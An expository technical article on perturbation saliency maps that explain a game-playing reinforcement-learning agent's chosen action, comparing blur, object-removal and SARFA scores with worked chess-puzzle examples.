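# Saliency maps that explain a game-playing agent's chosen action

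## Game-playing agents and perturbation saliency

A saliency map is an overlay on a game state that marks the parts that mattered to an agent's decision. It shades pieces or squares on a chessboard, and pixels in a frame from an Atari video game. Researchers borrowed the idea from image classification, where a saliency map shows which pixels led a network to label a photograph "robin". They now apply it to agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. These agents can play very well, but their networks contain no readable explanation of why they picked a move.

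*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they try to explain: an agent's whole way of playing, a stretch of play, or one action in one situation. A saliency map for a chosen move is meant to explain one action, which is difficult because an agent's outputs mix an estimate of how good its position is with one of which move is best. Earlier scoring rules mostly leave the two mixed. SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) tries to separate them by comparing a perturbation's effect on the chosen move with its effects on the alternatives.

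### States, actions and values

A state, s, is the situation the agent faces, such as a board position or the last few frames of a video game. An action, a, is something the agent can do there, and a policy is the rule by which it picks one. Rewards arrive as the game goes on (points, or a win at the end), and the return is their sum from now onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

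return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the return the agent expects if it plays action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose White has only three legal moves in a chess puzzle: a bishop move with a Q-value of 2, a rook move with a Q-value of 1 and a pawn push with a Q-value of 0. A greedy agent plays the action with the highest Q-value, so the bishop move is the chosen action and the other two are the alternative actions.

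The state value, V(s), is the expected return from the state under the agent's policy. It equals the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. A greedy agent always picks the bishop move, so V(s) is 2. The advantage of an action is Q(s,a) minus V(s), here 0, −1 and −2.

Under a greedy policy, the chosen action's advantage is always zero, as Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) point out in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If the best move is worth 2, its advantage is zero whether the second-best move is worth 1.99 or −50, so the advantage cannot measure how clearly the chosen move beats the rest. Subtracting the average Q-value instead of V(s) keeps that information, turning Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 into 1, 0 and −1. Wang and colleagues used a similar averaging step in their network, which estimates state value and advantages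 in separate streams, because it made training more stable. The step does not change the ranking of the actions.

Now take a black rook off the board, one that stands far from the action. White is better off whatever it plays, and suppose every Q-value rises by 3, to 5, 4 and 3. The state value jumps from 2 to 5. The bishop move is still best, and the advantages are 5 − 5, 4 − 5 and 3 − 5, the same 0, −1 and −2 as before. This holds for any constant c. Write s′ for the altered state and let Q(s′,a) = Q(s,a) + c for every action. The ranking cannot change, so a greedy policy makes the same choice, and therefore

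V(s′) = V(s) + c

Q(s′,a) − V(s′) = Q(s,a) + c − V(s) − c = Q(s,a) − V(s).

A piece can thus strongly affect the agent's estimate of its prospects without affecting its choice of move. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced SARFA, includes a close example from chess, in which the engine Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the tactic, yet removing it changes the Q-values of all moves by roughly the same amount.

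Wang and colleagues found the same split in the racing game Enduro, where they drew separate saliency maps for the value and advantage streams of their network. The value map highlighted the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the score display. The advantage map was nearly blank on an open road and lit up when a car was immediately in front, which is when steering left or right makes a difference. They show only two moments of play, so this is only an illustration.

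### The perturbation procedure

A perturbation is a deliberate change to the state, and a feature is any part of the state that receives its own score. Puri and colleagues outline the procedure that perturbation methods share, which is written below as an algorithm.

1. Query the agent on the original state s and store its outputs.
2. Pick a feature f and alter it, for example by taking a piece off its square or blurring a patch of the screen. Call the result s′.
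3. Query the agent again, on s′.
4. Compare the two sets of outputs, using only actions that are legal in both states, and store the result as a score for f.
5. Go back to the original state and repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other feature.
6. Shade each feature according to its score.

The condition about legal actions in step 4 matters in chess because removing a piece can make some moves legal and others illegal. If the removed piece is the one that makes the chosen move, that move drops out of the comparison, and the programmer needs a separate rule for that case.

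For the puzzle above, steps 1 to 3 might produce these Q-values (again invented):

| Piece removed | Bishop move (chosen) | Rook move | Pawn push |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Distant black rook | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| White knight that guards the bishop's new square | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Black pawn that hems in White's rook | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Which piece in the table is most salient depends on the scoring rule. If the score is the size of the change in state value, the distant rook comes first with 3, the pawn second with 2 and the knight last with 1. The knight scores only 1 because White switches to the rook move without it. If the score is how far the bishop move falls relative to its alternatives, the knight comes first and the distant rook scores 0. The second rule better matches how a chess player would explain the bishop move.

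Perturbation saliency requires choosing how to alter the state and how to turn the change in outputs into a score. A poor choice of either can spoil the map. The simplest way to alter an image is to cover a patch with a grey square. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, object that the square adds its own colour and edges, and the network may react to those. They blur the patch instead.

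*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) keeps the choice of how to remove a feature, but splits the scoring into two further choices, which behaviour of the model to examine and how to summarise each feature's influence on it. The paper describes 26 existing methods in terms of these three choices and recombines them to build more than 60 new ones. It also shows that removing one feature at a time is a choice. Suppose two knights guard the bishop's new square. Removing either one changes little, so both get low scores, although the move would fail if both were removed. Methods that average over many combinations of removed features can detect this, but they need many more queries. The best-known of these methods use Shapley values, from cooperative game theory.

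The procedure uses only an agent's inputs and outputs, so it works on agents whose internals are unknown. Puri and colleagues ran theirs on Stockfish, on the Go program MiniGo and on Atari networks that other researchers had trained, and needed only access to Q(s,a). It can be slow because every feature needs its own query. This is manageable in chess, where a position has at most 32 pieces, but an Atari frame of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 positions. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) needed about 11 seconds to make a single map when they blacked out one pixel at a time, and under three seconds when they used patches two pixels wide.

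Gradient maps use the derivative of a network output with respect to each input pixel. A program can compute these derivatives without a separate query for every pixel, but it needs access to the network's internals. Covert and colleagues describe a gradient as a perturbation of infinitesimal size. This description suits pixel brightness better than it suits a bishop, which is either on its square or off it. Greydanus and colleagues add that the gradient can point towards images that no game would ever display, and they blame this for making the maps hard to read. Attention maps display weights that some networks compute to set how much each part of the input contributes to later layers, so they exist only for networks built that way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that the claim that these weights explain a network's output needs testing,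 and they cite several studies that cast doubt on it.

### Softmax and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Comparing actions with one another is easier when the Q-values are on a common scale. The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

P(s,a) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)), where the sum runs over all actions b.

Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and Q-values of 5, 4 and 3 become exactly the same shares.

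The second line shows the equal shift again. Adding c to every Q-value multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(c), which leaves the shares unchanged. Doubling the Q-values to 4, 2 and 0 changes the shares to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (rounded), so the result depends on the units of the agent's return. The 0.67 measures the bishop move's Q-value relative to the others, not the probability that the agent plays the move, since a greedy agent plays it every time.

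The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one set of shares lies from another. For shares P and R over the same actions it is

KL(P‖R) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / R(a)).

If P is (0.5, 0.5) and R is (0.9, 0.1), then KL(P‖R) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51, and KL(R‖P) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and has no upper limit. Its value depends on the direction of comparison, so researchers who use it have to specify the direction. When the sets are the actions' shares before and after a perturbation, the divergence measures in a single number how much the perturbation changed those shares.

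### Plausibility and fidelity

A saliency map has plausibility if it matches what people consider important, and fidelity if it matches what drives the agent's output. Jacovi and Goldberg, who write about language systems and prefer the word "faithfulness", complain that researchers often confuse the two, which they consider dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the program reached it, which is worse for the judge than an explanation that looks wrong.

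It is easy to build a map that is plausible but has no fidelity. For example, a grandmaster could shade the pieces that matter in a position without consulting the agent. Chess players would find the map sensible, and it might well help them solve the puzzle, but it would contain no information about the agent. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and perform better, although the highlights are unrelated to how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject both human judgement of an explanation and users' success at a task as evidence of fidelity.

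The reverse case arises when an agent plays for reasons no person would guess. Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent for the table-tennis game Pong that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, their map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had exploited the game's predictability and didn't need to watch the ball closely. If they are right, the map has fidelity but little plausibility. But a defective map of an ordinary agent could look the same, so inspecting the map isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

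Perturbation maps have some advantage here because each score records how the agent's outputs actually changed. A high score for the knight means that the outputs changed when the knight was removed, but it doesn't establish that the agent played the bishop move because of the knight. The altered position may be unlike anything the agent met in training, and its response there may reveal little about the original position. The map also can't be checked directly against the agent's reasoning, which can't be observed. Every test of fidelity is a proxy with its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes validating such tests as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs, because no method would meet a strict yes-or-no standard.

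With game-playing agents, one also has to specify which output the map should be faithful to. Huber and colleagues stress that a Q-value reflects both the value of the state and the value of the action, and that people who apply saliency maps to such agents often ignore this. In the puzzle, a map that shades the distant black rook most heavily correctly shows what changes the state value, but it is wrong as an explanation of the bishop move.

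## Earlier scores based on changes in policy, value and Q-value

Two perturbation methods preceded SARFA, and both can highlight pieces, like the distant rook, that have little to do with the chosen move. Greydanus and colleagues blur a patch of the screen and score it separately by how much the agent's policy changes and how much the state value changes. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) score a whole object by how much the chosen action's Q-value falls when they remove the object.

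### Blurring the screen

Greydanus and colleagues studied agents trained with A3C (Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic), which gives an agent two outputs. The actor is the policy, a probability for each action, and the critic is an estimate of the state value, V(s). One network computes both. Its input is a greyscale frame of 80 by 80 pixels, which passes through four layers that detect local patterns and then a recurrent layer that carries information over from earlier frames. The final layer has one unit for each action and one for the value. A softmax turns the raw outputs of the action units, called logits, into probabilities.

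To perturb the frame around a pixel (i,j), the method mixes the frame with a blurred copy of itself:

Φ(I,i,j) = I × (1 − M) + A × M

I is the current frame, A is the blurred copy, and M is a mask of weights between 0 and 1. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. The mask is a bell curve centred at (i,j) with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. With the peak scaled to 1, the weight is about 0.61 at a distance of five pixels and 0.14 at ten. Pixels near (i,j) therefore come almost entirely from the blurred copy, while those far away stay as they were. In Pong, blurring the ball makes its position uncertain without adding a new object.

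The blur affects only the current frame, while the recurrent layer retains information from earlier frames. A low score therefore means that the outputs hardly depend on that patch of the current frame, though the agent may have used the same patch earlier. For example, the Pong agent whose map left out the ball may have retained the ball's path from earlier frames.

The blur itself can also mislead some agents. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) applied the method to simulated robot arms in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* and found that some agents confused the blurred patch with the target, so they filled the patch from an average of many frames instead.

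Greydanus and colleagues compare the outputs before and after the blur in two ways. The logit of action a is z(a) in the original state and z′(a) in the altered state.

Policy-change score = ½ Σ (z(a) − z′(a))², where the sum runs over all actions

Value-change score = ½ (V(s) − V(s′))²

They interpret the policy-change score as a gradient in one direction, from the real frame towards the blurred one. They suggest that this restriction makes their maps easier to read than ordinary gradient maps.

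Scoring every pixel would require 6,400 altered frames, so the method blurs around only every fifth pixel in each direction, which requires 256. It then enlarges the 16-by-16 grid of scores to the size of the game screen. Neighbouring blurs overlap, so one small object can raise several scores. The policy scores usually appear in blue and the value scores in red.

### Logits and shifts of all outputs

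Greydanus and colleagues used logits instead of softmax probabilities because logits produced sharper maps. A likely reason is that the probabilities barely change once the agent is nearly certain. Suppose the logits of three actions change from 10, 0 and 0 to 8, 0 and 0. The policy-change score is 2, but the top probability falls only from 0.9999 to 0.9993.

The drawback appears when all the outputs shift together. If three logits all rise by 3, the softmax probabilities don't change, yet the score is ½ × (9 + 9 + 9) = 13.5. More generally, if the logits of n actions change by amounts d(a) with an average of m, then

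½ Σ d(a)² = ½ n m² + ½ Σ (d(a) − m)².

The term ½ n m² comes from the common shift, which does not affect the policy. Only the other term measures how the actions change relative to one another. A patch can therefore appear in the policy map without changing any action's probability.

How often this happens to an A3C agent depends on the network, because training adjusts the policy only through the softmax, which leaves the overall level of the logits arbitrary. The problem is more predictable when the outputs are Q-values, because pieces like the distant rook shift all of them. Dai and colleagues also compared logits, although they considered using the KL divergence between the two policies, which ignores a shift common to all the logits.

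### Removing whole objects

Iyer and colleagues object that people can't make much sense of pixel-level maps. A gradient map for Ms. Pac-Man shows a vague region of the maze, and a viewer can't tell whether the agent responded to a ghost or to the pills beside it. They want to rank objects instead. There is no obvious way to take a derivative with respect to a ghost, so they erase the ghost and query the agent again.

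The program first finds the objects by template matching. It slides a small picture of an object, such as a ghost, across the screen and computes how closely each position matches. A companion paper by Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes this step in more detail. They made the templates by hand and measured the match with a normalised correlation coefficient, which subtracts each picture's average brightness so that the match depends on the pattern rather than the overall brightness.

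On 100 hand-labelled frames from each of five Atari games, the detector raised no false alarms. The share of objects it found ranged from 88% in Riverraid to 96% in Freeway and Bank Heist, and was 92% in Ms. Pac-Man. An object that the detector misses receives no score, even if the agent depends on it heavily.

The program then paints over one object at a time in the background colour and computes

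Q-difference score = Q(s,a) − Q(s′,a), where a is the chosen action.

A positive score means that the agent's value estimate for the chosen action drops when the object is removed. Iyer and colleagues call such an object "good". A negative score marks a "bad" object, such as a ghost in the agent's way. They say that scoring k objects takes 2k queries, but k + 1 are enough because the original state needs to be queried only once.

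In their main example, the agent moves right, and the map shades Ms. Pac-Man and the pills along the path to the right. Saulières points out that the icon for the player's remaining life stays white. Iyer and colleagues compare the two maps by eye and conclude that the object map is clearer than the gradient map. This is a judgement of plausibility and doesn't show which map has more fidelity.

### The three scores on the chess puzzle

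The chess puzzle, where the Q-values start at 2, 1 and 0, shows how the scores differ. Suppose White's queen is far from the main play and removing it lowers every Q-value by 3. The other three pieces have the same effects as before, so removing the black pawn raises only the rook move's Q-value.

The agent in the puzzle has no logits, so the policy-change score uses its Q-values. Huber and colleagues did the same for agents that output Q-values. The column for softmax shares applies the same formula to the Q-values after a softmax.

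| Piece removed | New Q-values (bishop, rook, pawn) | Policy-change, Q-values | Policy-change, softmax shares | Value-change | Q-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White queen | −1, −2, −3 | 13.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Black pawn | 2, 4, 0 | 4.5 | 0.35 | 2 | 0 |
| White knight | −1, 1, 0 | 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Distant black rook | 5, 4, 3 | 13.5 | 0 | 4.5 | −3 |

The bishop move works because of the knight, so a map of that move should rank the knight first, but no column does. The Q-difference score gives the queen and the knight 3 each because the bishop move's Q-value falls by 3 in both cases and the score ignores the other moves. It gives the black pawn 0 for the same reason.

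The policy-change score is 4.5 for both the pawn and the knight because it adds up squared changes over all the actions, and in each case one action changes by 3. The queen's score is three times as high because all three actions change. Using softmax shares lowers the queen's score to 0, but the policy-change score still fails on the pawn, which now ranks above the knight. The Q-difference score fails on the queen instead.

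The queen always affects the value-change score, but whether the pawn does depends on how much it changes the rook move's Q-value. A greedy agent's state value is its highest Q-value, so the pawn affects the score only because the rook move's Q-value rises above the bishop move's. If the rook move had risen only from 1 to 1.5, V(s) would have stayed at 2 and the score would have been 0. An A3C agent has a probability for every action, so an improved alternative can change its state value even if that action remains second-best.

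Squaring also discards the direction of a change. Removing White's queen lowers White's value by 3 and removing the black rook raises it by 3, but both pieces get a value-change score of 4.5. Their Q-difference scores are 3 and −3. Squaring exaggerates large effects too, since a change three times as big scores nine times as much. This can make a map look tightly focused only because squaring makes its weaker regions fainter.

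Puri and colleagues criticise the earlier methods for both kinds of error. In their chess example, where a bishop move traps the rook and queen, they also point to a pawn that affects only an alternative move. Whether such a pawn belongs on the map depends on the question. This pawn is the reason the agent doesn't prefer the rook move, so someone who asks why the agent chose the bishop move over the rook move would want to see it, but someone who asks what makes the bishop move work would not.

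### Uses of the earlier scores

A score that reacts to the queen is correct if the aim is to find what determines the state's value. Greydanus and colleagues used the value-change score for this purpose on Breakout, where a strong agent digs a tunnel through one side of a brick wall so that the ball bounces along the top and scores quickly. Before the agent starts to dig, the value map highlights little. Twenty frames later it highlights the far left of the wall, and it keeps highlighting it for the next 70 frames. The map shows when the tunnel begins to affect the agent's value estimate, which is difficult to see from the play alone.

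The Q-difference score is also useful for this purpose, because the chosen action's Q-value rises and falls with the value of the state. Huber and colleagues tested a method that applies the same score to square patches instead of objects. Its maps regularly highlighted the in-game score, as did those of every other method they tested except SARFA. The in-game score is a good indicator of how well the game is going but a poor reason to move left or right.

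The policy-change score is most informative when it is low. A high score could come from a shift common to all the logits or from a change to some alternative action. But if blurring a ghost leaves every logit unchanged, the blur can't have changed the comparison between any two actions. Greydanus and colleagues found something close to this in weak Ms. Pac-Man agents, whose maps highlighted the corridors they had already cleared but neither the ghosts nor Ms. Pac-Man herself. This led them to check the rewards, and they found that the agent received zero when a ghost caught it, so it had little reason to learn that ghosts were dangerous.

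With strong agents, the policy and value maps can highlight the same object at successive stages of play. In Space Invaders, the policy map highlights an alien as the agent takes aim, and the value map highlights it as the agent shoots, when a reward is close. Greydanus and colleagues also saved agents every ten million training frames and compared their maps. The early maps of Breakout were unfocused. Later, the policy map highlighted the ball and paddle, and the value map highlighted the tunnel. The same approach can reveal that an agent relies on hints planted on the screen.

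These examples come from the researchers' own interpretations of videos, so they show what someone might infer from the maps, but not how often such inferences are right. Huber and colleagues later found that the policy-change maps depended only weakly on the learned weights of the output layer, which is a reason to interpret them cautiously.

Scores are harder to compare across frames than within one. Greydanus and colleagues shrank the contents of the agent's memory by 1% and measured how much the policy outputs changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball hit the paddle. They note that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment, in which case the peak is weak evidence about memory in particular. A sudden rise in the score of a screen patch could have the same explanation.

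The Q-difference score can show whether a particular object affected the agent's estimate of its move's value. Li and colleagues compared a standard agent with one that also received object positions as input, on 1,000 Ms. Pac-Man states from a human's game. The agents chose the same action in 98% of the states. In one of the others, a ghost is just to the left of Ms. Pac-Man, and the standard agent moves left, straight towards it. Its map highlights a pill on the left but not the ghost, which suggests that its estimate for moving left didn't account for the ghost. The other agent's map highlights the ghost, and that agent moves right. Li and colleagues chose this case from about 20 disagreements, so it is only an illustration.

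A natural fix is to subtract the state value from the Q-value and score the change in the result, which is the chosen action's advantage. Saulières lists one later method, by Yan (2023), that uses the advantage. In the puzzle, the bishop move's advantage stays at 0 without the queen (−1 minus −1), so the queen correctly scores zero. But it falls to −2 without either the knight (−1 minus 1) or the black pawn (2 minus 4). The advantage removes the common shift but doesn't show whether the chosen move became worse or an alternative became better.

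## SARFA and the comparison with alternative actions

Unlike the advantage, SARFA lowers a feature's score when the chosen action became worse relative to the alternatives only because one of them improved. Puri and colleagues build the score from two quantities, specificity and relevance. Specificity measures how much perturbing the feature lowers the chosen action's value relative to the alternatives. Relevance measures how little the perturbation changes the alternatives' values relative to one another. A feature scores highly only if both quantities are high.

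### Specificity

P(s,â) is the softmax share of the chosen action â in the original state s. The softmax includes only actions that are legal both before and after the perturbation.

The program computes the same share in the altered state s′ and takes the difference:

Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â)

With Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 again, and the first action chosen, that action's share is about 0.67. If all three values fall by 1, its share stays the same and Δp is 0. If only the chosen action's value falls, from 2 to 0, its share drops to about 0.21 and Δp is about 0.45.

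Adding the same amount to every action's value doesn't change the shares, so Δp is also 0.45 if the chosen action stays at 2 and both alternatives rise by 2. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain a preference, since the chosen action loses its lead either way.

A saliency map based on Δp alone would still highlight the black pawn in the chess puzzle. If only the third action's value changes, rising from 0 to 3, the chosen action keeps its value but its share falls to 0.24. Δp is then 0.42, almost as large as when the chosen action's own value collapsed.

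### Relevance

To separate these two cases, SARFA leaves the chosen action out and computes a second softmax over the alternatives only:

R(s,a) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)), where the sum runs over all actions b except â.

The KL divergence then measures how far the perturbation moved these shares, and a simple formula turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

D = Σ R(s′,a) × ln(R(s′,a) / R(s,a))

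K = 1 / (1 + D)

When only the chosen action falls, the alternatives keep their shares, so D is 0 and K is 1. When the third action rises from 0 to 3, the alternatives' shares go from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.12 and 0.88. This gives

D = 0.12 ln(0.12/0.73) + 0.88 ln(0.88/0.27) ≈ 0.83

and K is about 0.55.

K can't serve as a saliency score by itself, because a piece that affects nothing doesn't change the alternatives' shares and so gets the maximum K of 1. K also stays at 1 when every alternative rises by the same amount, since this doesn't change their shares either. Puri and colleagues describe relevance more broadly, as a low score for any feature that alters the expected rewards of the other actions, but K changes only when those rewards change relative to one another.

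### The combined score

SARFA's score is the harmonic mean of Δp and K:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A harmonic mean is low whenever either input is low. An ordinary average would give a piece with no effect a score of 0.5, because Δp would be 0 and K would be 1. The geometric mean and the minimum also avoid this problem, but Puri and colleagues found that the harmonic mean agreed best with the pieces that chess experts marked.

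| Perturbation | New Q-values | Δp | D | K | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values fall by 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the chosen action falls, by 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Only the third action rises, by 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

With K fixed at 1, the rise of the third action would score 0.59. The relevance term lowers this unwanted score by about a fifth, to 0.48.

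It has even less effect on features with a small Δp. Rearranging the formula gives

1/S = ½ (1/Δp + 1 + D),

so D matters only if it is large enough to compare with 1/Δp. If Δp is 0.42, then 1/Δp is 2.4 and a D of 0.83 makes a visible difference. If Δp is 0.05, then 1/Δp is 20, and the same D lowers the score only from 0.095 to 0.092.

The four pieces of the chess puzzle score as follows.

| Piece removed | New Q-values (bishop, rook, pawn) | Δp | K | S |
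|---|---|---|---|---|
| White knight | −1, 1, 0 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Black pawn | 2, 4, 0 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| White queen | −1, −2, −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Distant black rook | 5, 4, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The knight now ranks first, which it did not do under any of the earlier scores, and the queen and the distant rook disappear from the map. But the black pawn remains a close second, even though it has no effect on the value of the bishop move.

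### Why an improved alternative can keep a high score

The pawn scores so highly because removing it helps the rook move, which was already the best alternative. The rook move starts with a share of 0.73 among the alternatives and can't go above 1, so D stays below ln(1/0.73), or 0.31, and K stays above 0.76. In general, if a single alternative with share r improves, D stays below ln(1/r). The relevance term therefore reduces the score least when the perturbation improves the agent's second choice, which is also the alternative most likely to overtake the chosen action.

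The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters here. Puri and colleagues measure the divergence of the perturbed shares from the original ones, as above. Huber and colleagues, when they restate SARFA for their Atari agents, write the arguments in the opposite order:

D = Σ R(s,a) × ln(R(s,a) / R(s′,a))

This version can grow without limit when the best alternative improves, because the shares of the remaining alternatives are in the denominator and shrink towards zero. With it, the black pawn's score falls from 0.65 to 0.60. If removing the pawn raised the rook move's value by 10 instead of 3, the published order would give 0.71 and the reversed order 0.41. The difference may be just a notation error, but anyone who reimplements SARFA has to choose an order, and the reversed one serves the purpose of the relevance term better.

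The relevance term can also lower the score of a piece that does matter to the chosen action. Suppose the chosen move and the second-best move both attack the enemy queen. A chess player would surely count the queen as part of the reason for the chosen move. Removing the queen lowers the chosen move's value from 2 to 0 and the second-best move's from 1 to −2, while the third move's stays at 0. The chosen move loses as much as it did in the table above, where the score was 0.62, but now Δp is only 0.20, K is 0.55 and S is 0.29.

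### The bishop move to b6

In Puri and colleagues' chess example, White's bishop moves to b6 (Bb6), trapping Black's rook on a5 and queen on c7. White's knight on a4 protects b6, so if the queen takes the bishop, the knight takes the queen.

The web page *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, which accompanies the paper by Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020), compares the Q-values before and after each of three removals.

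Removing the white knight leaves Bb6 unprotected, and the Q-value of Bb6 falls much more than those of the other moves, so Δp is large and the knight gets a high score. Removing the white queen on d1 lowers the Q-values of all the moves about equally, so Δp is small and the queen gets a low score.

The black pawn on c6 shows why SARFA needs the relevance term. Removing the pawn raises the Q-value of another bishop move, Bb4, so Bb6's share of the total falls even though its own Q-value doesn't change. SARFA lowers the pawn's score because the alternatives to Bb6 have changed relative to one another.

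How much the score falls depends on how good Bb4 was to begin with. A chess position usually has dozens of legal moves, so an unremarkable alternative may start with a share of only 0.03. K can then fall as low as 0.22. With K that low, a Δp of 0.5 would give a score of about 0.31, compared with 0.67 when K is 1. If Bb4 was already White's clear second choice, the pawn would keep most of its score.

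The black rook, the black queen and the white knight stand out on the finished map. Puri and colleagues explain that the move exploits the positions of the rook and queen, and that the knight protects the square the bishop moves to. This matches how a player would explain the tactic. The formula doesn't guarantee the rook a high score, however. A bishop on b4 would also attack a5, so removing the rook could reduce the value of both bishop moves.

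### Maps of other moves and games

The formula also works for an action the agent didn't choose, if that action replaces â. Puri and colleagues drew separate maps for the three best moves in one chess position. One of the moves, the queen move Qd4, protects a pawn on g7. The pawn is salient on the map for Qd4 but not on the maps for the other two moves.

This illustrates action-specificity more directly than the comparison with other methods does, because only the action varies while the agent and position stay the same. Value-change and policy-change maps would look the same for all three moves, since neither formula refers to a particular action. Iyer and colleagues' Q-difference score could produce three different maps, but all three would include any piece that shifts every Q-value.

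Other examples show familiar chess tactics. In one, Stockfish gives up its queen with Qxh7. The black king has to take the queen, and White then moves a rook to h5. This is checkmate because a white bishop guards the king's escape square on g6. The map shades the white queen, rook and bishop. In another, White gives up a rook on d6 so that its bishop can pin the black rook that recaptures. The pinned rook can't move without exposing its king, and White can then attack it again by advancing the e4 pawn, which the map shades.

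The maps contain less information than these explanations. Three shaded pieces don't show that the rook will go to h5 or that the bishop guards g6. Puri and colleagues supply the sequence of moves from their knowledge of chess. A player who hasn't seen the mate still has to find it before confirming that the right pieces are shaded.

For Go, Puri and colleagues chose a puzzle in which four white stones threaten three black stones in a corner, and the program MiniGo starts to surround the white stones in response. SARFA's map shades the four white stones and the nearby black stones that may help capture them. Greydanus and colleagues' method shades almost every stone on the board, and Iyer and colleagues' method shades only a few. In the Atari games Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, SARFA's maps cover smaller areas of the screen than Greydanus and colleagues' maps.

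Puri and colleagues selected all these examples, so the pictures can't show how often SARFA does better. The Atari frames came from Greydanus and colleagues' published code, which somewhat limited the choice. A smaller shaded area is also weak evidence, because a tightly focused map can still be wrong. The chess and Go examples at least have known solutions, so a reader can check the maps against them, though this tests plausibility rather than fidelity.

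### The scale of the Q-values

The softmax depends on the units of the agent's return, so SARFA does too. The table below repeats the two perturbations that scored 0.62 and 0.48, with every Q-value and every change multiplied by the same factor.

| Factor | Only the chosen action falls | Only the third action rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

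The agent and its choices are the same in every row. At the smallest scale, the softmax shares are nearly equal and change little, so the relevance term hardly matters. At the largest scale, the relevance term almost completely suppresses the improved alternative.

Scaling up the action values, however, turns Δp into something close to a yes-or-no measure of whether the chosen action loses first place. For example, if perturbing a piece lowers the chosen action's value from 2 to 1.5 and leaves it in the lead, the piece scores 0.21. If all the values are multiplied by 10, the score falls to 0.01, so a piece that contributes a quarter of the move's value nearly disappears from the map.

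Huber and colleagues rescaled the rewards in their Atari games so that the smallest possible reward was 1. This makes the units comparable across games, but the Q-values still depend on how often rewards arrive and how heavily the agent discounts later ones. Another option is to divide the Q-values by a constant, usually called a temperature, before the softmax. Puri and colleagues' formula has no temperature, which is equivalent to setting it to 1 regardless of the units.

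Shading each map relative to its own highest score can hide the problem, because a map with a maximum of 0.09 then looks as vivid as one with a maximum of 1. This does not change the ranking of features within a map, but the table shows that the scale can also change how much higher one feature scores than another.

### Negative scores

Δp is negative when a perturbation increases the chosen action's share. If removing an enemy piece raises the chosen action's value from 2 to 4 and leaves the alternatives at 1 and 0, that action's share rises from 0.67 to 0.94. Δp is then −0.27, K is 1 and the formula gives −0.74.

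Puri and colleagues define saliency as a number between 0 and 1, but their paper gives no rule for this case. Leaving the formula as it is would be a mistake, because a harmonic mean makes sense only for positive numbers. If Δp is −0.4 and K is 0.3, for example, both the numerator and the denominator are negative, and the score is

2 × 0.3 × (−0.4) / (0.3 − 0.4) = 2.4.

A piece that holds the chosen move back would then outrank every piece that supports it.

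Negative values aren't rare, because whenever one action's softmax share falls, at least one other action's share must rise. In the chess puzzle, removing the white knight lowers the bishop move's share by 0.58 and raises the rook move's by 0.42. The knight therefore has a positive Δp on a map of the bishop move and a negative one on a map of the rook move.

The simplest rule is to set the score to 0 whenever Δp is negative. This keeps the scores in the intended range, but the map no longer shows which pieces count against the chosen move. The Q-difference score retains such pieces as "bad" objects, and SARFA could retain them with a second map for negative values of Δp.

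### Too few alternatives

If the state has only two actions, there is only one alternative, and its share among the alternatives is always 1. D is therefore always 0 and K is always 1, so SARFA reduces to 2Δp / (1 + Δp) and the relevance term has no effect.

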